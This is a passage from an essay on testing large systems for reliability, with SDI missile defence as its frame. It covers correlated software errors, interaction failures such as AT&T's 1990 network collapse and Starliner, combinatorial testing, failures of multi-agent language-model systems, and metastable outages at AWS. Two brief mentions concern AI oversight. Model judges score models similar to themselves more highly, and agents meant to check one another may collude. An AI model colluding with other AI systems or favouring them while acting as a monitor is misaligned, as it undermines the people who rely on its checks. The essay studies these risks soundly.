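To reduce shared errors, the panel suggested letting different vendors build platforms with their own hardware and software, as long as all the platforms followed the same communication rules. Errors in one vendor's system, the panel wrote, "are not likely to be duplicated in other systems". This variety would require more testing, because a trial of one vendor's platform is weaker evidence about another's. If one design needs 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 percent, three designs need 900.

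The panel was less certain in its chapter on software research. It recommended studying whether programmers make highly correlated errors, since such errors would count against *N-version programming*, in which separately written programs vote on each answer.

The computer scientists Knight and Leveson had already run an experiment on this question by the time of the panel's report, and published it the following year as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They used a simplified anti-missile problem from an aerospace company. A program had to read simulated radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threatening object, and signal the launch of an interceptor if they did. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, under instructions not to discuss the project with each other. The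 researchers accepted a version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, which were different for each version.

The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Each version had to produce 241 results per input, and the researchers counted any discrepancy as a failure.

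Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and all 27 did so on more than 99 percent. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. If every program had failed independently on 1 percent of inputs, a higher rate than any of them actually had, eight or more would have failed together only about once in five billion inputs.

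This could happen without the students copying each other, because some inputs are harder to handle than others and people tend to make mistakes in the same places. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

This effect can be large. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is difficult, that each program has an even chance of failing on a difficult input, and that no program fails on anything else. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 4,000, although neither programmer influenced the other. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one input in four million.

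Knight and Leveson used students, and professional teams might make different mistakes. The shared specification is another limitation of their experiment, although vendors for a missile defence would also share communication rules and a description of the expected attack. Knight and Leveson also cited a report of common faults in about half of the European systems that used redundant software in practice. They concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care and allow for shared errors when calculating its reliability.

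Separately written programs are particularly helpful when a system can stop safely. The Airbus A310 airliner used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to continue the flight and land. The Swedish railways had a similar system, which turned signals red when two programs disagreed. A missile defence cannot stop safely, because missiles get through while a platform is switched off. None of these systems raises an alarm if both programs make the same mistake.

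### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have recently measured the same effect in large language models, which are AI systems that learn to generate text from large collections of writing. Competing companies build these models, so researchers can use them to test whether different vendors make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards that rank models on standard tests and a résumé-screening task. One of their datasets, published by the Stanford AIMS Lab as *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, covers 71 models and 13,868 multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would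 agree a third of the time.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same provider, or with the same internal structure, made more similar errors. But errors were also highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even those with different providers and different structures. Mistakes in the tests' answer keys may explain part of this correlation. When the key is wrong, two models that answer correctly appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of a very accurate model's apparent errors.

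Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore developed a measure of overlap in models' mistakes that corrects for chance agreement. They analysed more than 130 models and found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*. They also found that models judging other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

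Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied voting by a panel of nine leading models from seven families, which judged how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another. Kohli compared their judgements with those of 100 people for each item. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent voters. In the formula for missiles, a correlation of about 0.44 between every pair would reduce nine units to the equivalent of two.

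These figures show that separate companies can produce systems with strongly correlated errors, though the figures themselves do not carry over to missile defence software, whose makers would not all have learned from the same public text. Engineers therefore have to measure the correlation before relying on a variety of vendors. They can run each vendor's platform on the same simulated attacks, without connecting the systems, and compare which attacks each one fails to handle. If each vendor chooses its own tests, the results will give a failure rate for each platform but will not directly measure how often the platforms fail together.

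## Interactions that appear when tested parts are joined

Tests that keep the platforms apart cannot show what happens once they exchange messages, which is where Parnas expected the surprises.

An *interaction* is behaviour of joined parts that tests of each part alone do not show. Suppose two weapon platforms are each programmed to leave a missile to the other if the other is at least as close to it. When engineers test either platform alone, it shoots at every missile. The pair also works well when one platform is closer. But when they are equally close, each leaves the missile to the other and neither shoots, even though both programs meet their specification and every message arrives correctly.

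Engineers can confuse an interaction with two simpler faults. A *component fault* occurs when a part fails to meet its own specification, for example when a radar reports the wrong distance. Better component tests can find it. An *interface mismatch* occurs when one part sends something in a different form from the one the other part expects. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. Engineers can usually find a mismatch by sending a known value across the link and checking what arrives. Neither kind of test would catch the problem with the two polite platforms, because it arises in a situation that the rule's designers did not consider.

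Whether a failure counts as an interaction depends partly on which tests were run. A tester who simulated a neighbour at exactly the same distance would have exposed the flaw with only one real platform. But testers cannot easily know which of a vast number of situations to simulate.

### Counting the combinations

The *order* of an interaction is the smallest number of parts that engineers must join to see it. A system of *n* parts contains *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) different groups of *k* parts. For 100 parts the numbers grow quickly:

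| Parts in the group | Groups among 100 parts | Time to test every combination of states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 6 days |
| 3 | 161,700 | 5 years |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1,240 years |

The last column assumes that each part has ten relevant states and that testers try one combination per second. It leaves out the order and timing of events, which can also matter.

Designers can remove most of these groups by limiting which parts communicate. If each of 100 platforms exchanges messages with only four neighbours, there are 200 linked pairs instead of 4,950. This is a good argument for the Eastport panel's small battle groups, but it holds only if the designers know every way one part can affect another. Parts also affect each other through shared clocks, memory, power and physical movement, which a diagram of message links leaves out.

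### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why small failures become disasters in some systems. He classified systems by how their parts affect each other and by how much slack they have.

*Interactions* in Perrow's scheme are linear if a part affects only the parts that come after it, as on an assembly line. They are complex if a part can affect many others in different areas of the system, often in ways that operators cannot see. *Coupling* is tight if steps must follow each other in a fixed order and on time, and loose if there is room for delay, substitution or another route. Perrow placed real systems in all four combinations:

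| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow expected the worst trouble in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complexity lets failures combine in ways nobody anticipated, and tight coupling leaves operators no time to work out what is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because he thought they followed from the nature of the system, however careful its operators were.

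Perrow did not provide a way to measure either dimension, so an analyst can easily call a system complex after it has failed. The scheme is more useful for comparing designs. A missile defence in which each platform waits for orders from a central computer is tightly coupled. The panel's platforms, which could fight without messages from their neighbours, would be much more loosely coupled. But any architecture would still have to respond within the time the attack allowed.

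### The dispute over the telephone network

Supporters of SDI could point to the public telephone network as a huge computer system that worked. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president at AT&T Bell Laboratories and a former chair of the Defense Science Board, told a Senate hearing that systems on the ground comparable to SDI's had demonstrated most, if not all, of the essential attributes of battle management. He called the telephone network the system "most applicable to the issue at hand".

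People who designed and maintained Bell Laboratories' telephone switches wrote to Congress, in a passage the Office of Technology Assessment quoted, that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when engineers first connect it to the network, despite rigorous tests. Even the simplest software upgrade introduced serious errors. New software entered service with about one error per thousand lines that extensive testing and simulation had not found.

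The two statements are compatible. Buchsbaum described a network that had become dependable, and the designers described how it became dependable, through connecting equipment, watching it fail and repairing it. The designers' letter is the more relevant evidence for inferring the behaviour of a whole from tests of its parts, because it concerns what happens when tested parts are first connected to the real system.

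The Office of Technology Assessment listed characteristics that lead people to trust large systems, and compared SDI with the telephone network and with Safeguard, the missile defence of the 1970s:

| Reason to trust the system | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have used and misused it heavily | Yes | No | No |
| Engineers can predict its working conditions | Yes | No | No |
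| A failure does little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Its requirements seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineers understood earlier systems like it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its design is simple | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Its developers followed a disciplined process | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) would have lacked three advantages of the telephone network. Telephone engineers could measure traffic and compare it with mathematical models. They could also take a faulty switching centre out of service while calls were routed around it, or put the old equipment back. People who abused the network had little interest in destroying it because they generally wanted to use it.

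Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, later measured how dependable the network was. American telephone companies had to report every failure that affected more than 30,000 customers, and Kuhn analysed 303 reports from April 1992 to March 1994. The network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time. Software errors caused 14 percent of the failures but only 2 percent of the downtime, measured as the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the failure in minutes.

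Kuhn used Perrow's scheme to explain this record. The network's interactions are complex, because switches constantly exchange information about traffic and about each other's condition. But that information also loosens the coupling, because it lets a switch send a call by another route. About half of the software in a switch detects and corrects errors. Operators watch the switches day and night, and they ended many software failures within an hour, often by restarting a switch.

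The protective software had a drawback, because 31 of the 44 software failures occurred while a switch was already recovering from something else. Recovery combines conditions that don't occur together in normal operation, and engineers have fewer chances to observe it. The two years Kuhn studied also began after the network's most spectacular software failure, which started with a recovery.

### The collapse of AT&T's network in 1990

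At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January 1990, a switch in New York City had a minor hardware problem. According to AT&T (1990), it stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it reset itself, then resumed operation, as its designers intended.

After the first switch reset, its first new call signalled to neighbouring switches that it was working again, and each neighbour began to update its records. If a second message from the same switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second, the neighbour's program damaged data it was still using, and the neighbour also shut down and reset. When it resumed, it sent its own closely spaced messages, which could disable other switches, including ones that had just recovered.

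*All Circuits are Busy Now* traces the error to a single line of code, a misplaced "break" statement, which makes a program leave a block of code. Larry Seese, an AT&T director quoted secondhand in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990), explained that the company had loaded the new software into all 114 of its long-distance switches in mid-December. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reported that about half of the calls dialled on the network did not go through. Engineers needed nine hours to stabilise the network, which blocked more than 50 million calls in that time.

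AT&T had tested the software rigorously in its laboratories and run it for about a month on 114 switches, the equivalent of nearly ten years on one switch. Neither the tests nor the month of service had produced the necessary combination of a neighbouring switch resuming work and two messages arriving almost together.

The faulty line was a component fault, and a tester who had thought of that combination could have found it with one switch and simulated messages. The nationwide collapse, however, came from switches interacting. A test of one switch would have shown a reset lasting a few seconds, which is harmless in a network that can reroute calls. The resets became serious because every switch ran the same program, and the messages that let switches reroute calls around a fault also meant that one reset could set off others.

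### The first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. Four ran the same primary program and compared results, so the spacecraft could keep flying if one failed. Because an error in that program could disable all four at once, NASA had another company write a backup program for the fifth. The backup computer monitored the data the primary computers requested from the sensors, so it could take over at any moment.

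About 20 minutes before the planned launch on 10 April 1981, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup, and it would not synchronise with the others. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, explained why. Garman was deputy chief of the spacecraft software division at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and described this chain of events:

1. When technicians switch on the first primary computer, it calculates a start time for its repeating tasks, to keep them in step with the measurements that the spacecraft sends to the ground.
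2. The calculation needs the current time. Separate clocks would give the computers slightly different values, so the program normally uses the time of the next task in its queue. The first computer to start should have an empty queue, and in that case it reads its own clock.
3. About two years before the flight, programmers had placed a shared routine ahead of the calculation. The routine contained a short delay, which put an entry in the queue. The program therefore treated a time slightly in the future as the current time.
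4. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay to cure a possible overload elsewhere. From then on, there was a 1-in-67 chance at each start that the calculated start time would seem to be in the past. The computer would then begin almost all of its tasks one cycle late.
5. A few tasks did not use the calculated time and stayed on schedule. One of them requested commands that had arrived from the ground, and it now ran one cycle early compared with everything else.
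6. The backup stopped following any group of data lines that carried unexpected requests, so that errors in the primary program could not contaminate it. It therefore ignored two of the four critical groups.

The four primary computers had run for almost 30 hours without visible trouble. Testing them alone would not have revealed the timing error, because it had no effect until the backup computer joined them.

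Most simulations began from a saved state because a complete start took too long. To find the fault, testers needed both programs, a realistic model of the measurement system and many complete starts. The fault had a 1-in-67 chance of appearing at each complete start, so they would have needed about 200 to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. It apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months before the flight. Garman explained that when such a fault does not recur, people are tempted to blame the laboratory equipment or to assume that another software change has fixed it.

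NASA restarted the computers on Friday night, which cleared the error, and launched on Sunday. The error would not have endangered the flight. Parnas used the incident to illustrate how hard it is to reason about several computers running at once, because there is no single sequence of steps for a programmer to study. The incident also limits the usual argument for separately written programs. The backup protected the Shuttle against an error shared by the four primary computers, but it had to be connected to them, and the connection created a new way to fail. Garman wrote that people in the project still disagreed about whether the backup had made the spacecraft more reliable overall.

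### Mars Polar Lander and Starliner

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to enter the Martian atmosphere. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so nobody could confirm what had happened. The review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory identified the most probable cause in March 2000.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect touchdown, so that the computer could switch off the descent engines. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could produce a brief false signal. The program stored a signal as genuine if it lasted for two consecutive readings. It began to act on the sensors at 40 metres, where a stored false signal would have made it shut down the engines. The lander would then have struck the surface at about 22 metres a second instead of the intended 2.4.

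Engineers had learned of the false signals by testing the legs. The system's requirements included having the computer ignore them, but this was missing from the programmers' instructions. Technicians ran a joint test of the legs and the computer that might have caught the omission, but they had wired the sensors wrongly, so no false signal reached the computer. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test with the legs unfolding. The board judged it almost certain that at least one leg would have produced a signal long enough for the program to accept.

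The separately tested parts can also be phases of a mission, as with Boeing's Starliner capsule. On its first flight to orbit, an uncrewed one on 20 December 2019, Starliner was supposed to copy the mission time from its Atlas V rocket. It did so too early in the countdown, so its clock was about 11 hours off. After separation, the capsule's computer carried out actions meant for another stage of the flight. The thrusters used too much fuel, and Starliner could not reach the International Space Station.

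Boeing had divided the mission into segments and tested each one. Its joint test with the rocket company ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the wrong time had any effect. Tests of later segments began with the correct time. Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, said afterwards that engineers would have found the problem if they had continued the joint test through the first engine burn in orbit.

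During the flight, engineers searched for other errors and found one in the program that would steer the service module away from the crew capsule after they separated. The error might have caused the two to collide. Engineers corrected it a few hours before Starliner landed safely. Boeing had tested the program with a simulated controller instead of the real one. A joint review by NASA and Boeing made 80 recommendations, of which 21 concerned testing and simulation, including running a complete simulated mission before each flight with as much real equipment as possible.

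The Starliner clock error was an interface mismatch, and the Mars lander probably failed because of a missing requirement. They belong with the Shuttle and AT&T failures because the separate tests looked satisfactory in every case. None of the four faults needed a full-scale test to reveal it:

| Failure | Smallest test that could have shown the fault |
|---|---|
| AT&T | One switch receiving two closely timed messages from a neighbour that had just recovered |
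| Shuttle | Primary and backup programs with realistic measurements, started from scratch many times |
| Mars Polar Lander | Unfolding legs with correctly wired sensors, connected to the landing program |
| Starliner | Capsule and rocket clock, from the countdown to the first engine burn |

This partly supports the Eastport panel, since tests of small groups can expose faults that bring down a whole system. But the table relies on hindsight, because engineers could not have known before the accidents which few of the possible combinations to test.

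### How many conditions must combine

Four famous accidents cannot show how common such faults are. *Analyzing Software Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Very few were coding mistakes confined to one module. The safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system.

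These errors had survived the earlier tests of individual modules. Few were coding mistakes, which suggests that the component tests were effective at catching those. Component tests cannot expose most of the other errors, because the tester works from the same requirements and the same beliefs about neighbouring parts as the programmer.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) offered a more hopeful result in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. They examined fault reports from several kinds of software and counted how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each failure. A condition might be a particular input value or setting. For example, a program might fail only when a file is empty and the user has also chosen a certain format. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions:

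| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in these collections required more than six conditions. If other software behaves similarly, engineers can find most faults without testing every possible combination. *Combinatorial testing* relies on this pattern, using a small set of tests that together include every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, and so on.

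Testing every pair of settings takes far fewer tests than testing every configuration, because each test covers many pairs at once. A program with 100 on-off settings has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible configurations. It has 4,950 pairs of settings, and each pair has four combinations of values, making 19,800 in total. A single test covers 4,950 of these, one for each pair, and ten well-chosen tests can cover them all.

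This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from the number of combinations alone that testing joined parts is hopeless. Several things limit how far it goes:

- The study counted conditions in a program's input and settings. It did not count separate machines or weapons in a larger system, where six interacting conditions might involve six different platforms.
- Testers must list the settings to vary. For the Shuttle, the list would have had to include the length of a delay in a routine that seemed to have nothing to do with the calculation it disturbed.
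- Many interactions depend on timing. A set of tests can include both "neighbour has just recovered" and "two messages arrive" without making the messages arrive a hundredth of a second apart.
- Someone must recognise a failure when it occurs. The laboratory that apparently saw the Shuttle fault did not.
- Fault reports contain only the failures that people noticed and explained. Failures that need many rare conditions are less likely to have appeared, so the percentages may be too encouraging.

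Combinatorial tests also do not give a failure rate. Testers choose them to cover as many combinations as possible, so rare combinations appear far more often than they would in use. A hundred such tests without a failure do not support the 3 percent bound on the failure rate that a hundred representative trials would. Combinatorial testing could have removed many faults from a missile defence battle group, but the enemy's decoys and tactics would still have included settings that no one had listed.

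### Groups of AI agents

Developers now build systems by joining AI models that companies have mostly tested one at a time. An *agent* is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, and a *multi-agent system* divides a task among several agents. One may plan the work, another write code and a third check it. The agents communicate in ordinary language, which is flexible but much easier to misunderstand than a fixed message format.

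*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents may fail in different ways from its individual members, partly because each agent acts on only some of the information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the possible failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that ought to compete or check each other may collude.

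Two driving agents, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones, usually failed to coordinate to let an emergency vehicle through. The same models almost always succeeded without the specialised training. Like the two platforms that each left a missile to the other, each agent followed a rule that would have worked with a different partner.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of multi-agent systems from seven popular frameworks (software kits for organising agents). They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's contribution, accounted for roughly a third of the failures. An earlier version of the study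 covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the researchers tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and organising their work differently, but neither was enough to solve the problem.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, just as capable people can fail in a badly run organisation. This is plausible for design faults, but records of failures cannot establish it because they do not show how the same models would have performed on their own. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a similar limit, because it classifies how communication breaks down over several rounds using only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

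Experiments that give the same work to one agent and to several provide better evidence. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 600 programming tasks based on real open-source projects. Each task asks for two new features in the same program, which can be written separately but could conflict if the work is not coordinated. When two agents each wrote one feature and could exchange messages, their success rate was on average 30 percent lower than when a single agent wrote both. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, did not do what they had said they would, and misjudged what their partner was doing.

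Because the models and features were the same, the comparison isolates the performance lost by dividing the work. A developer who knew only how well one agent could write both features would have overestimated how well two agents would do together.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published by Yubin Kim and colleagues in December 2025, shows that joining agents can also help. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and organisation with comparable computing budgets. Groups with a coordinating agent did 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which the agents could divide into separate questions. Groups of every form did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on a planning task in which every step depended on earlier ones.

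Groups of agents that worked separately and never checked each other also amplified errors 17-fold compared with a single agent, whereas a coordinating agent limited this to about fourfold. Removing communication, as the Eastport panel wished to do, made these systems less reliable because it also removed the chance to catch mistakes. Each of the panel's platforms, however, would choose and attack its own targets, and nobody would have to combine their answers into one.

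*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) divides a job into small steps and has several agents vote on each. Voting can correct occasional slips, but it helps much less when agents share errors, as the nine models in Kohli's study did.

Newer models have overtaken those in both experiments, so the sizes of the effects may have changed, but the general result matters more for the panel's argument. An agent's score when working alone did not determine whether a group of such agents would do better or worse, because that also depended on the task and on how the agents were organised. The effects still followed a pattern. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the measured results, using features such as the number of tools a task needed and how well one agent did alone. They then used it to predict the best form of organisation for combinations they had left out of the fitting, and were right 87 percent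 of the time. This was possible only because they had already tested many groups of agents.

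## Failures that appear only at full size or full load

Engineers can assemble a whole system, see it pass every small-scale test, and still not know how it will behave at full size. In its discussion of testing, the Eastport Study Group acknowledged that operating systems "may appear to work perfectly under light computing loads" and then fail when heavier loads produce unexpected combinations of delays and faults. The panel blamed most of these failures on simple oversights, and the rest on the very large number of circumstances that programmers must anticipate.

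The panel expected independent platforms to avoid part of this problem. A platform that doesn't track the whole battle has no more to compute when platforms are added elsewhere, so a small defence could grow into a large one without faster computers in each satellite. But a battle group's work also grows with the number of missiles it can see, which the attacker chooses, so a group that has handled five missiles correctly may not be able to handle 500.

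### How delay grows with load

A queue shows why results under light load can mislead. Suppose a computer handles requests one at a time, at an average of 100 a second. Requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random (mathematically, both the gaps between arrivals and the handling times follow exponential distributions). If λ requests arrive each second, a request spends an average of 1/(100 − λ) seconds in the system, including its wait:

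| Requests arriving per second | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 milliseconds |
| 50 | 20 milliseconds |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds |
| 99 | 1 second |

Requests that arrive at random sometimes cluster, and a computer that can handle 100 requests a second needs spare capacity to clear the resulting backlog. At 50 arrivals a second, half its capacity is spare. At 99, it can shrink the backlog by only one request a second, so another cluster usually arrives before the backlog is gone. Above 100, the queue grows for as long as the overload continues.

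A tester who measured the delay at 10 and 50 arrivals a second and drew a straight line through the results would predict a delay of 31 milliseconds at 99. The true delay is about one second, more than 30 times as long. In a missile defence, a delay that long could spoil an interception, because a warhead travelling at 7 kilometres a second moves 140 metres in 20 milliseconds but 7 kilometres in one second.

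An engineer who knows the formula would not make this mistake. Real systems are harder to predict because a request may pass through many queues and delay in one part can change how other parts behave.

### Faults that depend on the number of machines

Adding parts to a system slows some programs down, even if each part receives no more requests. In *Scalability Bugs*, Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) studied 38 faults from seven widely used systems that store or process data on many machines. The symptoms of these faults typically appear in large installations but not in small or medium ones.

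Nine of the faults were in Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many computers, called nodes. Each node regularly sends updates about the others to a node picked at random, and no central computer keeps track of them. If a node receives no recent update about another node, it marks that node as dead. When nodes join or leave, the others have to recalculate which node should hold which data.

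In one version, the time for this calculation grew with the cube of the number of nodes. A customer could go from 50 nodes to 100 without trouble, but adding 200 nodes to an existing 200 made the database unstable. The calculation took 64 times as long with 400 nodes as with 100. Updates queued behind it, so nodes marked working neighbours as dead, and users could not reach some of the data.

The calculation time rises smoothly, but users notice nothing until it exceeds how long nodes wait before declaring a silent neighbour dead. Counting failures at small sizes therefore gives no warning. When Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues reproduced three of the Cassandra faults with 32, 64, 128 and 256 nodes, two caused no false deaths at 128 nodes but many at 256.

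Measuring the calculation time would have shown a trend, but engineers cannot tell from the time alone whether the system will fail. In one of the faults, a long calculation caused harm only because it locked a table that the news-passing program also needed. The developers fixed the fault by giving the calculation its own copy of the table, without making the calculation faster.

Analysis of the design had not caught these faults either. Cassandra's developers had chosen their method of detecting dead nodes partly because it was supposed to work at large sizes, but the supporting analysis left out the time nodes need to process news while the database is growing. In the researchers' tests, that time ranged from a thousandth of a second to four seconds. A customer with more than 500 nodes reported another fault. The developers had no installation of that size to reproduce it on, and they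 tried to work out its effect mathematically but failed.

Stuardo Moraga (2022), in *Towards Scale-Checkable Systems*, later collected more than 350 such faults from ten systems. Neither study measured what share of all software faults depends on size, because the researchers selected only faults of this kind from the developers' records.

The same research group also found a way to test at large sizes without buying hundreds of machines. Many copies of a program running on one computer normally slow each other down, which makes the timing unrealistic. To avoid this, the researchers ran the time-consuming calculation once and recorded its answer and how long it took. In later runs, each copy paused for the recorded time and then used the recorded answer. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) used this method to imitate up to 512 nodes on one 16-core computer and exposed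 both known and previously unknown faults.

Testing full-size software in advance therefore does not always require full-size hardware. The method works only for calculations that always give the same answer to the same input and affect nothing else while they run.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A system can also handle its full normal load for months and then fail to recover from a brief interruption. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a *metastable failure*, an event pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own response keeps it there after the event ends.

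The queue from the earlier example can fail in this way if its users resend unanswered requests. Suppose users wait one second for an answer and send each request at most three times. The computer works through every request in order, including those that users have abandoned. With 80 new requests a second, answers take an average of 50 milliseconds, and only about two in a billion take longer than a second.

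Now suppose the computer stops for ten seconds. When it restarts, at least 800 requests are waiting, so a new request will wait at least eight seconds. Users give up and resend each request twice, so the computer now receives 240 requests a second when it can handle 100. The queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, described a system in this condition as "Up, but down. Working, but broken." It completes as many requests as ever, but users have given up on them by the time it answers.

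With fewer than 33 new requests a second, the computer would recover by itself, because even three times that number is within its capacity. Between 33 and 100, it works well until something interrupts it for long enough. Its owners could stay below 33, but that would leave two-thirds of the capacity unused. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) observed in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that operators knowingly accept this kind of risk because running at the higher load is much more efficient.

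A test at the full normal load of 80 requests a second would therefore almost certainly pass, however long it ran. To find the weakness, testers have to interrupt the system under heavy load and check whether it recovers.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of published incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one they observed from inside Twitter. Some of the reports were vague, so a few of these cases are only plausibly metastable. Retried requests sustained more than half of the failures. About 45 percent of the triggers were undetected bugs or engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and in more than 55 percent of cases engineers had to cut the load directly, for example by refusing requests. The researchers also attributed at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web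 Services (AWS) in a decade to metastable failures. This figure is a better guide to their importance than the total of 22, because it compares them with other serious failures at the same company.

One of those four combined slow growth with a sudden trigger. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, machines in its DynamoDB database had a time limit for fetching lists of the data they were responsible for. Customers had been adopting a new feature that made some of the lists much longer, and by September 2015 fetching the longest took nearly all the time allowed. A brief network fault then made many machines request their lists at once. The requests took too long, the machines retried, and about 55 percent of customers' requests to the database failed. Engineers could not add capacity at first because the overloaded service that supplied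 the lists did not respond to their commands, so they had to stop requests to it before they could repair it.

A system can get stuck in states other than overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier work concentrated on overload and left out metastable failures that take other forms. A tester who looks only for overload would miss them.

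### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB failed again in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes an interaction between tested parts, followed by a failure that depended on size.

Programs find DynamoDB through an address record, which three copies of an updating program kept current. The copies ran independently in separate groups of data centres so that the loss of one would not matter, but all three wrote to the same record. That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its list of addresses was up to date before it started, but by the time it wrote the list into the record, a second copy had already installed a newer one, which the old list replaced. The second copy then deleted the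 old list as part of its routine cleaning. This left the record empty, and no program could make a new connection to the database.

Engineers restored the record at 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours. The disruption lasted almost 12 hours more.

Another AWS program manages the physical servers on which customers start virtual computers. It keeps a temporary claim on each server, called a lease, and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the first failure, the leases slowly expired. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart the machines running the program,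 which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

The recovery then overloaded the next system. A backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual computers started without working connections. Automatic health checks failed to reach these computers and withdrew equipment from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching increased the load on the health checks. The last of the main disruptions ended at 2:20 p.m.

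AWS already tested its systems at large scale, but it later announced additional tests of lease recovery. The earlier tests had evidently not covered the case where nearly all leases must be renewed at once. With only a few servers, the program would have finished in time.

A missile defence could face a similar combination. Nuclear explosions might briefly blind many sensors, after which the computers would have to find all the missiles again while new ones were still arriving. Unlike AWS, the defence could not refuse work while it recovered.

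### How engineers tested Safeguard

The designers of Safeguard, the American missile defence of the 1970s, planned for overload. If too many objects appeared, the radar would measure each one less often. The computers would also prioritise guiding the short-range Sprint interceptor over displays, communications and the longer-range Spartan.

Bell Laboratories, which led the development, revised this overload response in 1972 after studying how many objects the radar and computers could handle. But the schedule left no time to test it fully. *SAFEGUARD System Evaluation*, an account of the work, lists it as "an untested capability" that was nevertheless part of the software.

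The live trials took place on Meck Island, in the Kwajalein missile range. Of 70 missions, 12 failed:

| Cause of failure | Missions |
|---|---|
| The target missile | 4 |
| A Sprint interceptor | 3 |
| A Spartan interceptor | 3 |
| Computer hardware | 1 |
| Misidentified target | 1 |

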